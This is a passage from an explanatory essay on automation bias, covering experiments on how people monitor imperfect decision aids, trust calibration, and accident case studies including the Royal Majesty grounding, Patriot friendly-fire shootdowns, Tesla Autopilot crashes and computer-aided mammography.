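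Most such experiments use automation that fails far more often than anything in real service. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people watched three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. A miss is harder to notice because it looks like any other quiet moment, with no alarm to draw attention to the place where the error is.

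Detection doesn't always fall as reliability rises. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched three displays at once, with automation that was 70%, 85% and 95% reliable respectively. They caught roughly the same share of failures on each. Eye tracking showed that they also divided their attention about equally, as if they had formed one opinion of the whole system. So the rarity of failures on one display isn't enough to make them harder to catch. People may have to learn that one part of a system is more reliable than the rest before they neglect it.

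### When failures are rare, warning signs mislead

The rarity of errors can still affect how people interpret what they see. Suppose an odd reading appears in 90% of the cases where the aid is wrong and 5% of the cases where it is right. If the aid is 90% reliable, 1,000 cases will produce about 90 odd readings when it is wrong and 45 when it is right, so two in three odd readings indicate an error. With a 99% reliable aid, only about 15% do, and with a 99.9% reliable aid, fewer than 2% do.

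The reading is equally informative in all three situations, but an operator who investigates it will usually find a fault when using the worst aid and almost never when using the best. After dozens of fruitless investigations, most people would stop. Whether they should stop depends on the stakes, as the rule for checking implies. With the best aid, someone who dismisses the reading will be right 98 times in 100 but will miss most of the aid's errors.

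This explains errors only when the evidence is ambiguous, which it was not for the students in Berlin.

### Skipped checks usually go unpunished

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model in which experience with an aid changes how closely people check it. The model starts with a person's tendency to check too little, which depends on the aid, the person and the workload. People with a strong tendency give less attention to information that could expose an error. The model then has one feedback loop for when the aid is right and another for when it is wrong.

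When someone skips a check and the aid is right, they save effort and suffer no harm, so they become more likely to skip later checks. Parasuraman and Manzey compared this to *learned carelessness*, the habit of neglecting precautions that people develop when neglecting them has no bad consequences. If the aid is wrong and the person finds out, they trust it less and check it more closely, at least for a while.

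A more reliable aid gives people longer to form the habit of skipping checks. If someone skips 50 checks in a row, the chance that the aid made no errors in those 50 cases is about 0.5% for a 90% reliable aid and 61% for a 99% reliable one.

A failure can correct a person's trust in an aid only if the person notices it. Sibley and colleagues found that trust fell among participants who detected the failures and rose among those who didn't. The participants who most needed to trust the aid less had counted its error as another success.

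In the doctoral dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. When the share of warnings that were genuine was ten percentage points higher, people acted on warnings without checking about seven points more often. When the share of silences that were correct was ten points higher, they accepted silence without checking about nine points more often. With the same ten-point differences, they checked warnings about five points less often and silences about nine points less often. These figures for checking are much less certain, since only three studies measured it for warnings and two for silences.

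On average, people in those few studies checked 59% of warnings and 35% of silences. If that is typical, it helps explain why misses are harder to catch than false alarms. In Foroughi and colleagues' experiment with three displays, people overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

Checking a more reliable aid less often isn't necessarily a mistake, since an operator who monitored optimally would do the same. In later experiments, Schuler found that people gave up some accuracy at detecting threats to spend more time on a tracking task. Learned carelessness is worrying because people also learn from errors they never discovered, as if these were successes.

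### Losing track of what is happening

People's situation awareness can also fade while an aid works well. In a NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) distinguishes failing to notice that something is wrong from failing to understand what is wrong. Even someone who notices and understands the problem may have lost the manual skill to fix it, as Bainbridge warned.

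Wickens models what people notice by predicting where they look. In his model, people are more likely to look at part of a display if it stands out, if they expect something to happen there, and if it matters to their task. They are less likely to look if it is far enough away that moving their eyes there takes effort. Reliable automation leads operators to expect nothing new from a gauge, so they are less likely to look at it, even if it is as visible and important as ever.

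Relying on an aid also weakens understanding, because people remember something better if they produced it themselves, which psychologists call the *generation effect*. An air traffic controller who chooses a new altitude for an aircraft is likely to remember it. A controller who only approves a computer's choice may forget the altitude, and so understand the traffic less well when the next conflict arises.

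Wickens describes an experiment that used a simplified version of a NASA robotic arm. Operators had to steer the arm past a hazard to a target while combining the views from three cameras. Some steered entirely by hand, some followed a line on the screen that showed the correct path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line for them. After several hours of practice, everyone completed six trials with correct information. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, so the line led into a table. The warning that the arm was close to a hazard also failed.

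When the information was correct, operators did best with the autopilot, followed by the guidance line. When the information was wrong, the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone most often with the autopilot. Operators with the line did only slightly worse than those who steered without either aid. The line and the autopilot used the same wrong coordinates, so the difference must have come from the operators' role. Operators with the line had to keep looking at the arm because they were moving it themselves.

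Fitri Trapsilawati ran another experiment, in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into conflict with a third one. Half the participants also had a display showing the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. The bad advice did far less damage among these participants, and they answered more questions about the traffic correctly.

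Wickens attributes the side view's benefit to better situation awareness. But the view also showed the conflict the aid had missed, so it may have helped by making the bad advice easier to check. Participants without it had no picture of the aircraft's altitudes and would have had difficulty catching the mistake, however alert they were.

### Is the first failure the worst?

If people learn to be careless while an aid works well, they should handle its first failure worst. They also do not expect a failure they have never seen, which is why Wickens regards the first one as especially dangerous. The controllers' results fit this view.

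Some of the earlier experiments had similar results. Thackray and Touchstone's students took twice as long as unaided students to notice the aid's first failure, but hardly any longer to notice the second. In the Berlin experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

But other people kept making errors after their aid had failed many times. The aid in Skitka's study failed every five or six minutes, and the students still followed its wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people whose automation had constant reliability caught only a third of its failures, although it failed repeatedly throughout the session. If one failure were enough to restore vigilance, both groups should have done much better.

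The corrective loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model may reconcile these results. The Berlin students learned that the aid had misled them because the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair. Someone who overlooks a failure in a busy simulation doesn't learn that the aid can fail, so they are no better prepared for the second failure than for the first. Even people who notice a failure may not change their behaviour if they still have other tasks to attend to.

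Some experiments show how people handle a first failure but not whether they handle later ones differently, because there was no second failure to compare it with. In the robotic arm trials, the only failure came at the end, and Molloy and Parasuraman's automation failed just once per session.

### The same aid can help and harm

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder showed in 2001 that an aid's effect can vary widely depending on whether the aid is right. They had 27 airline pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice can collect on the wings or on the tail, and the remedies are almost opposite, so a pilot who confuses the two can make the situation worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a display that showed what to do.

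Pilots without an aid stalled on 30% of encounters with ice. Correct advice reduced this to 18%, but wrong advice raised it to 89%. If pilots behaved the same way whatever the aid's reliability, it would have to be right more than about 83% of the time to prevent more stalls than it caused. With an aid that was right 99% of the time, they would stall on about 19% of encounters overall, compared with 30% without one, but a pilot who received its rare wrong advice would still be far more likely to stall than one who had no aid.

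Pilots probably stalled so often under wrong advice because they had little time and no easy way to find out where the ice was. The experiment is therefore evidence of how much damage bad advice can do when checking is difficult, but a poor guide to how often people skip a check they could have made. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the ice.

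Ericka Rovira and her colleagues found a similar difference in 2007, when 18 people made targeting decisions in a military simulation. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70% when the advice was wrong. With an aid that was 80% reliable, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. With a 60% reliable aid, both reduced accuracy.

If an aid describes a situation wrongly, a person can still reach the right decision, because they have to work out what to do and may notice that something doesn't fit. A recommendation removes much of that work, which may be why it helps more than a description when it is right and harms more when it is wrong.

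### Do more capable aids fail harder?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey tested this idea across 18 experiments. They compared systems by *degree of automation*, or how much of the work a system takes over. Hospital software, for example, might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or control the pump that delivers a drug, with each step taking over more of the work. A system can also do more within a single step, such as by proposing one treatment instead of listing several.

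The researchers expected a higher degree of automation to improve performance while the system works and make it worse when the system fails. Wickens calls this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely the ranking matched each outcome. A score of +1 means the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

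| Outcome | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages all fit the lumberjack effect, but individual experiments varied widely. Five found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The scores measure only how consistent a relationship was, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third.

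The second row covers people who had to take over a task after the automation stopped, which is different from catching an error while the automation appears to work. An operator may notice a breakdown immediately and still struggle to do the job by hand.

The fourth row also cannot show that a loss of awareness caused omission and commission errors, because it partly measures those errors. The researchers counted them as signs of poor situation awareness, alongside direct tests of what people knew.

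The most influential finding came from six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose an action. In these experiments, the score for performance rose to +0.68 with working automation and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues inferred that people become much more vulnerable once a system chooses actions for them. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group. Results from Sarter and Schroeder and from Rovira and colleagues support the same conclusion, but they concern wrong advice rather than breakdowns.

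Students took part in most of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the effect with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerised system that took over varying amounts of the work. Their situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, but the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with failures.

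Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks may not predict how people will perform in a control room. A licensed crew has several members, years of training and detailed procedures, any of which might compensate for what automation takes away.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the failure in the simulator was a plant valve that did not close. The automated procedure system kept working, and a good aid might be expected to help with such a fault. They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference. They added that the operators' own ratings suggested the operators felt less involved as the automation did more.

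The objection about the valve is persuasive for performance after a failure. But it doesn't explain the improvement in situation awareness, since the lumberjack effect predicts a loss of awareness before anything fails. Wickens and colleagues objected to that result because the test had asked operators which readings mattered most, and someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They conceded that few studies had tested real operators in complex settings and called the question open. The lumberjack effect therefore has reasonable support in laboratory tasks, but nobody has yet shown how far it extends to experts at work.

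### Fewer failures, more of them uncaught

People may be less likely to catch a failure as an aid becomes more reliable, but that does not mean that a more reliable aid does more harm. An experiment that reports only the share of failures people caught cannot tell us how many errors get through in total, because a better aid also fails less often. The number that get through is

uncaught errors = cases × failure rate × share uncaught.

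Suppose a hospital replaces a 90% reliable aid with one that is 99% reliable, and its doctors become so much less watchful that they overlook 70% of the aid's errors, up from 20%.

| Aid | Cases | Failure rate | Share uncaught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| New | 1,000 | 1% | 70% | 7 |
| New, with five times the use | 5,000 | 1% | 70% | 35 |

When the new aid gets a case wrong, the patient is 3.5 times as likely to suffer from the error as when the old aid got one wrong. But patients are much safer overall, because each patient's risk of an uncaught error has fallen from 2% to 0.7%. Someone who investigated only the new aid's errors would see the decline in vigilance and could easily conclude that the hospital was wrong to switch.

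In this example, even doctors who stopped checking would let through only 10 errors per 1,000 cases. Reduced vigilance can therefore cancel out a tenfold fall in errors only if people used to catch more than nine in ten of them. If the doctors had overlooked 5% of the old aid's errors, 5 would have got through, fewer than the 7 that get through with the new aid. A more reliable aid is most likely to increase the number of uncaught errors where people were already very good at catching them.

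Total harm can also grow if people use the new aid more, or for more serious work. In 5,000 cases instead of 1,000, 35 errors get through, although the risk in each case is still 0.7%. In the same 1,000 cases, the 7 errors will do more harm than the old 20 if each is on average about three times as damaging. That could happen if the hospital starts using the aid for cancer drugs instead of minor prescriptions, or if errors go unnoticed for longer.

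In general, total harm rises if

(change in cases) × (change in failure rate) × (change in share uncaught) × (change in harm per error) > 1,

where each change is the new value divided by the old one. In the example, the failure rate is multiplied by 0.1 and the share uncaught by 3.5, which together make 0.35. The number of cases and the harm per error would therefore have to grow by a combined factor of more than 2.9 to outweigh the improvement.

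More harm from the aid's errors doesn't necessarily mean more harm overall, because the extra 4,000 cases previously had to be handled without the aid. The aid adds 15 uncaught errors to the original 20. If doctors working without it would have made more than 15 uncaught errors in those cases, and each error would have been about equally harmful, patients as a whole are better off.

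## How does misjudging what a system can do lead to accidents?

People decide how closely to check an aid partly by what they think it can do. These beliefs don't always predict behavior, since Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed its wrong advice. But someone who overestimates a system has little reason to check it, even when a check would help. Lee and See describe several ways in which trust can fail to match a system's ability. Official investigators found similar mismatches in the grounding of a cruise ship, the shooting down of two friendly aircraft and a series of car crashes.

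### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Besides calibration, the match between trust and capability, Lee and See also consider *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a pharmacist uses four programs that are right in 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% of cases, and treats each as about 85% reliable. Her trust is right on average, but it doesn't change when capability does. She will check the worst program too little and the best one too much. Similarly, the people who judged coloured dots changed their use of an aid too little as it became more reliable.

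*Specificity* is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the system and a particular time. With high *functional* specificity, a person trusts each function or mode according to its own record. With high *temporal* specificity, a person's trust changes as the system's ability changes.

A user who correctly judges a system's average reliability can still misjudge a particular case. For example, a driver might correctly believe that a navigation device gives the right instruction 95% of the time, and still trust an instruction that is wrong.

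| | Instructions | Correct | Actual reliability | Driver's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 800 | 792 | 99% | 95% |
| Old town centres | 200 | 158 | 79% | 95% |
| **All roads** | **1,000** | **950** | **95%** | **95%** |

Suppose a wrong turn is ten times as much trouble as checking the road signs, and checking always reveals the error. At the device's overall error rate of 5%, checking saves on average only half as much trouble as it takes, so the driver never checks. In town centres the error rate is 21%, and checking there saves about twice as much trouble as it takes. The driver will therefore take 42 wrong turns in town that were worth preventing, even though their beliefs about the device's overall record are correct.

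The same thing can happen over time. A device may be right 95% of the time over a year but wrong at almost every corner in the week after a city reverses its one-way streets. Drivers can expect this if they know that the device reads a stored map, but not if they know only that it has been right for years. Lee and See similarly distinguish between trust based on a system's *performance* (its record), its *process* (how it works) and its *purpose* (what its designers meant it for). A record is little help in new conditions, where a user needs to know the system's process or purpose.

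A general inclination to trust machines differs from misplaced trust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. They suggest this may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

### How trust changes after a fault

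John Lee and Neville Moray studied how trust changes over time in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. According to Lee and See's summary, a fault had its largest effect on trust straight away, and the rest of the effect wore off gradually. Lee and Moray described this with an exponential curve. In its simplest form,

loss of trust remaining after time *t* = initial loss × e^(−*t*/*τ*),

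where *τ* is the time constant. After one time constant, 37% of the loss remains, and after three, 5%. An equation based on this idea accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

Trust that changes slowly lags behind changes in the system's reliability. If engineers repair a fault in a minute and trust takes an hour to recover, operators will spend most of that hour relying on the system too little. Lee and Moray also found that trust did not recover fully when the automation became reliable again. Lee and See suggest this is partly because operators who have switched to manual control can no longer see how the automatic controller would have performed, so they cannot learn that it has improved.

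Lee and See point out that two operators who start with almost the same opinion of an automated system could end up trusting it to very different degrees, because one tries it and gains confidence while the other never finds out how good it is.

When a fault is left unrepaired, operators' trust in the system falls until they understand the problem and learn to work around it. Trust then recovers even though the fault is still there. This recovery is often sensible, but it becomes risky if operators conclude that they now know how the system fails.

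In Lee and Moray's experiments, trust had high functional specificity, meaning that a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in others that worked independently. But the people who watched Foroughi and colleagues' three displays did not distinguish between them. Lee and See think the degree of specificity depends on the information operators receive and their goals. An operator can learn more from a pump that visibly fails than from a display that misses a target without any sign of it.

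### Expecting a machine to be nearly perfect

People also bring expectations to a system they have never used. The students who expected an automated detector to make far fewer errors than a fellow student had not seen either one work. Lee and See describe research from 2002 in which Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues found that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated ones in practice. People who expect a machine to be almost perfect may stop using it once they see it make mistakes.

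High expectations could therefore lead people to rely on a system too much before they first notice an error and too little afterwards. A person's mistakes are less surprising, so they should damage trust less. The evidence for this difference is mixed. In another pasteurisation experiment, by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, some operators handed the pump to an automatic controller and others to what they thought was another person but was actually the same controller. Trust dropped quickly in both groups when the controller's performance declined.

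None of this can happen if a system loses an ability without any visible fault.

### A ship seventeen miles off course

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in clear weather, with 1,509 people on board, when it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The officers had thought the ship was in the shipping lanes, 17 miles away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated how a modern ship with experienced officers could stray so far without anyone on the bridge noticing. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), it traced the error to the first hour or so of the voyage.

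The ship's autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna began to separate at its connection. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's compass heading and speed. These estimates did not correct for wind or current, which were both pushing the ship west. The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot, which treated them as satellite fixes. According to the NTSB, the ship drifted away from its route for more than 34 hours while the map on the radar screen showed it on course.

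The receiver did give a warning. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The officers knew what the letters meant and had seen them before, but all testified that they had not noticed them on this voyage.

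Their earlier experience of GPS trouble helps explain why. They had often seen what they called "chopping", when a poor signal made the radar map jump about and usually set off a loud autopilot alarm. They had learned to deal with it by changing the autopilot's mode for a few minutes. They could reasonably have concluded from this that they would know when the GPS was unreliable, but on the way to Boston the map never jumped and the alarm never sounded.

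The alarm went off only if the receiver's position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning were more than 200 metres apart. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and the same speed, so they agreed almost perfectly while both were wrong, and the alarm could not sound. The captain's precaution had a similar flaw. He required officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the position from the GPS. When he visited the bridge and compared the chart with the radar map, both positions came from the GPS.

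The ship also had an independent source of position, a Loran-C receiver, which uses signals from radio stations on land. After the grounding, it showed where the ship really was. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing them, because otherwise the officers should have noticed the growing gap.

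Further signs appeared during the last few hours.

| Time | What happened | How the officer on watch responded | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A target appeared on the radar | He took it for the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes | Probably a buoy marking a wreck, about 15 miles from the one he expected |
| From 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | He acknowledged the reports and did nothing more | The red lights were on Nantucket |
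| By 21:45 | The next buoy did not appear | He told the captain he had seen it | The ship was nowhere near it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | He acknowledged the report and did nothing more | Probably shallow water |

The second officer, who was on watch from 20:00, said he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He thought the radar might have failed to pick it up. He had therefore noticed evidence against the map and explained it away. Only one of the Berlin students was shown to have done the same. He also had the radar set to a range of six miles, when a twelve-mile range would have shown Nantucket.

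The officers' good experience with the GPS was a poor reason to skip a quick comparison with Loran-C, although they had no idea that the GPS could fail with so little warning. They were already in the chart room when they plotted a position, so reading a second receiver might have taken a minute. One minute every hour for the ship's three years in service comes to about 440 hours. If the checks had prevented only this accident, they would have saved about $16,000 for each hour of work. Even if just one ship in twenty ever suffered such a failure, the saving would average about $800 an hour, before counting the risk to passengers.

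The equipment makers had made a similar mistake about each other's products. Raytheon designed the GPS receiver to mark its data as invalid when it switched to dead reckoning. STN Atlas did not program its autopilot to read that mark because its designers expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send blank positions or stop transmitting. Whoever installed the system also had not connected a louder external alarm to the receiver, although it had a connection for one.

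The NTSB named the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge as part of the probable cause, along with the cruise line's poor training, the system's design and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. It cited Mosier and Skitka's work on how automation biases decisions. It also applied Wiener and Curry's warning that people may come to treat a backup alarm as their main source of information to the officers, who had stopped reading the receiver's status and waited for the autopilot's alarm instead.

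### Friendly aircraft that matched the profile of a missile

The Patriot is a US Army system that detects incoming missiles by radar and fires its own missiles to destroy them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Late on 22 March, a battery mistook a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait for an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar transmissions, and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an F/A-18C returning to its aircraft carrier, killing its US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

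The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software classified objects partly by flight path. Its programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. This made the criteria very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the programmers should have used much narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

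A second safeguard failed. Military aircraft carry a device that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The battery sent the encrypted signal but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's device had lost power. The cockpit instruments might not show such a fault, and the Tornado's crew had checked that the switches were in the right position. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have it loaded.

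The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry, which had witness statements about the engagement. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The crew had little to check the symbol against, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have led them to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably also have helped, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

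That training suited the war the designers had in mind. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, found that the Patriot would need to operate largely automatically under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

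These results could have led a crew to trust the Patriot too much. Its nine missile hits show how well it deals with missiles, but they are almost no evidence of how often it mistakes an aircraft for one. The overall error rate could also mislead a crew, because two aircraft in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which sounds negligible. An officer about to fire needs to know how likely it is that the object on the screen is an enemy, so the share of engagements that were mistakes is more relevant. In that war it was two of 11 (nine missiles and two aircraft), or 18%. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports the same percentage and calls it unacceptable.

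The Army had not prepared its officers to ask that question. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air. The British inquiry similarly found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising general types of threat, but not spotting false alarms.

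Kahn and colleagues use the Patriot as an example of automation bias and treat the crew's decision to fire as a commission error. That label is doubtful in the Tornado case, because the Patriot crew asked the aircraft to identify itself and got no answer, and most of the information that would have contradicted the symbol was elsewhere. The US military's investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The people who misjudged the system's abilities were mainly those who wrote its criteria and decided how crews should use it.

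### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver supervises, so it is not a decision aid. A driver who fails to step in has accepted the car's actions rather than its advice. The closest parallel in the earlier experiments is the monitoring that Parasuraman's group studied. But drivers still have to judge what the system can do, and most do so without any training.

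Engineers rank driving automation from level 0, which has none, to level 5, at which a car would never need a driver. Tesla's Autopilot is at level 2, which means the person is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals. Tesla's names suggest more automation than that, especially "Full Self-Driving Capability", which it gave to a more advanced version. "Autopilot" is less clearly wrong, since pilots have to supervise autopilots too, as the Eastern Airlines crew near Miami failed to do in 1972. But drivers who have never flown an aircraft may not know that autopilots need supervision.

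Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the car hit the trailer. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. He could have learned from those alerts that the car needed his attention, but not that it might fail to recognise a trailer.

A few weeks earlier, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, had tried the system himself. He wrote in an email that he became "so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits" because he was busy with calls and messages, and he acknowledged that this was not a recommended use. The name is unlikely to have misled McNeill, so a smooth ride may be enough to make a driver stop paying attention. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who had first used a more capable system carried their trust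 over to others that might be less capable. This is a failure of specificity, and a misleading name could make it worse by encouraging drivers to think of different systems as alike.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nearly a thousand crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use. Its initial investigations found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. It also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and a way to suspend Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update came with a written summary that owners could skip. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked.

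Courts and state regulators have since considered who is responsible. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. The driver was using Autopilot and had been reaching for a dropped phone. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading. That finding doesn't show that the name caused any particular crash. To measure the name's effect, researchers would need to compare drivers who use the same system under different names.

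### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators start from accidents, so they rarely learn how often the same behaviour did no harm. The NTSB quotes a study of 100 accidents at sea in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35. That figure would mean more if we also knew how many crews on uneventful voyages had the same gaps. If officers skipped a comparison between two receivers on 90% of all voyages, and skipping it made no difference to safety, investigators would still find a skipped comparison before about 90% of groundings.

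The NTSB could show that a glance at the Loran-C receiver would have revealed the *Royal Majesty*'s error, because the receiver was working and showing the correct position. The missing check was therefore a cause of this grounding, but that doesn't establish whether an officer who skips such checks is being unreasonable.

Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The chief officer saw a radar target at about the time, distance and bearing at which he expected a buoy, but it was a different buoy that happened to be there. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. If the ship had been on course, nobody would have criticised him for accepting the target as the buoy he expected.

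The second officer is harder to defend in this way, because the signs on his watch accumulated. Suppose a missing buoy, unexplained red lights and discoloured water each occur on one ordinary voyage in 20, for unrelated reasons. An officer could dismiss any one of them and usually be right, but all three would occur together by chance on only one voyage in 8,000. Hindsight exaggerates the weight of each sign, but by the end of that watch he had enough evidence to call the captain, even without knowing the outcome.

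Much of what investigators know about operators' beliefs comes from people who misremember or have reason to present themselves well. Airline pilots who were not under investigation still recalled signs of a fire that never existed. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers were questioned as part of an investigation, and the cruise line dismissed the second officer after the accident. The NTSB had a record of the ship's course and speed but not of where anyone had looked, so it had to infer that the officers read the coordinates on the GPS screen without noticing the letters beside them.

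Investigators also have to decide which causes to emphasise. The British inquiry into the Tornado listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Register's article on the findings included a description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", but the inquiry's summary describes the crew as fully trained. Reliance on technology is easy to blame after almost any accident of this kind, because a system's error matters only if the crew relied on the system.

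The Defense Science Board's count of 41,000 flights gives some idea of how many opportunities for error there were, but it doesn't show how often a Patriot crew trusted the system's classification and was right to. Most uses of automation have no comparable record. We know that McNeill missed his exits and came to no harm only because he mentioned it in an email.

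## Does automation bias occur with medical software and AI assistants?

Medical researchers can study how doctors rely on software without waiting for an accident. They show many doctors the same images, for which the diagnoses are already known, and compare their answers with and without the software. They ran such experiments on mammograms long before AI assistants existed.

### Marks on a mammogram

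In the early 2000s, researchers were testing software that marked suspicious places on breast X-rays. The person reading the X-ray looked at the marks and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. An unmarked cancer could lead to an omission error, and a false mark could lead to a commission error.

Alberdi and colleagues looked for both omission and commission errors in 2004. One group of readers judged a set of mammograms with the software's marks, and another judged the same set without them. Of the cancers that the software failed to mark, the unaided readers found 46% and the aided readers found 21%. The evidence for commission errors was weak. The experiment shows how a missing mark affects a reader's chance of finding a cancer, but not whether the software made screening better or worse overall, because the set contained far more of the software's failures than a reader would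 meet in a clinic.

Mammogram readers had good reason to take the software's marks less seriously than the absence of marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), the software placed 340 marks on 120 women's mammograms. All of the women had received a negative result, but 31 turned out to have cancer before their next screening. The software marked something in 73 of the 89 women without cancer, so anyone who used it would soon have learned that most marks did not indicate cancer.

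Even so, all 19 radiologists in that study recalled more women when they had the software. They recalled cancer-free women in 23.9% of readings with it and 16.9% without it. They also found more of the cancers, 42.1% compared with 32.2%. That looks like a real benefit, but a radiologist can find more cancers without any software, simply by recalling more women. A standard measure called *d′* separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes:

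*d′* = *z*(share of cancers recalled) − *z*(share of cancer-free women recalled),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The pooled readings give a *d′* of 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it. The marks seem to have made the radiologists readier to recall women, but hardly any better at telling who had cancer.

The software also helped least with the hardest cases. It marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers thought the original readers should have caught, but only 5 of the 20 that had left minimal signs. A reader who took an unmarked image as reassurance would therefore be wrong mainly about cancers that were already hard to see.

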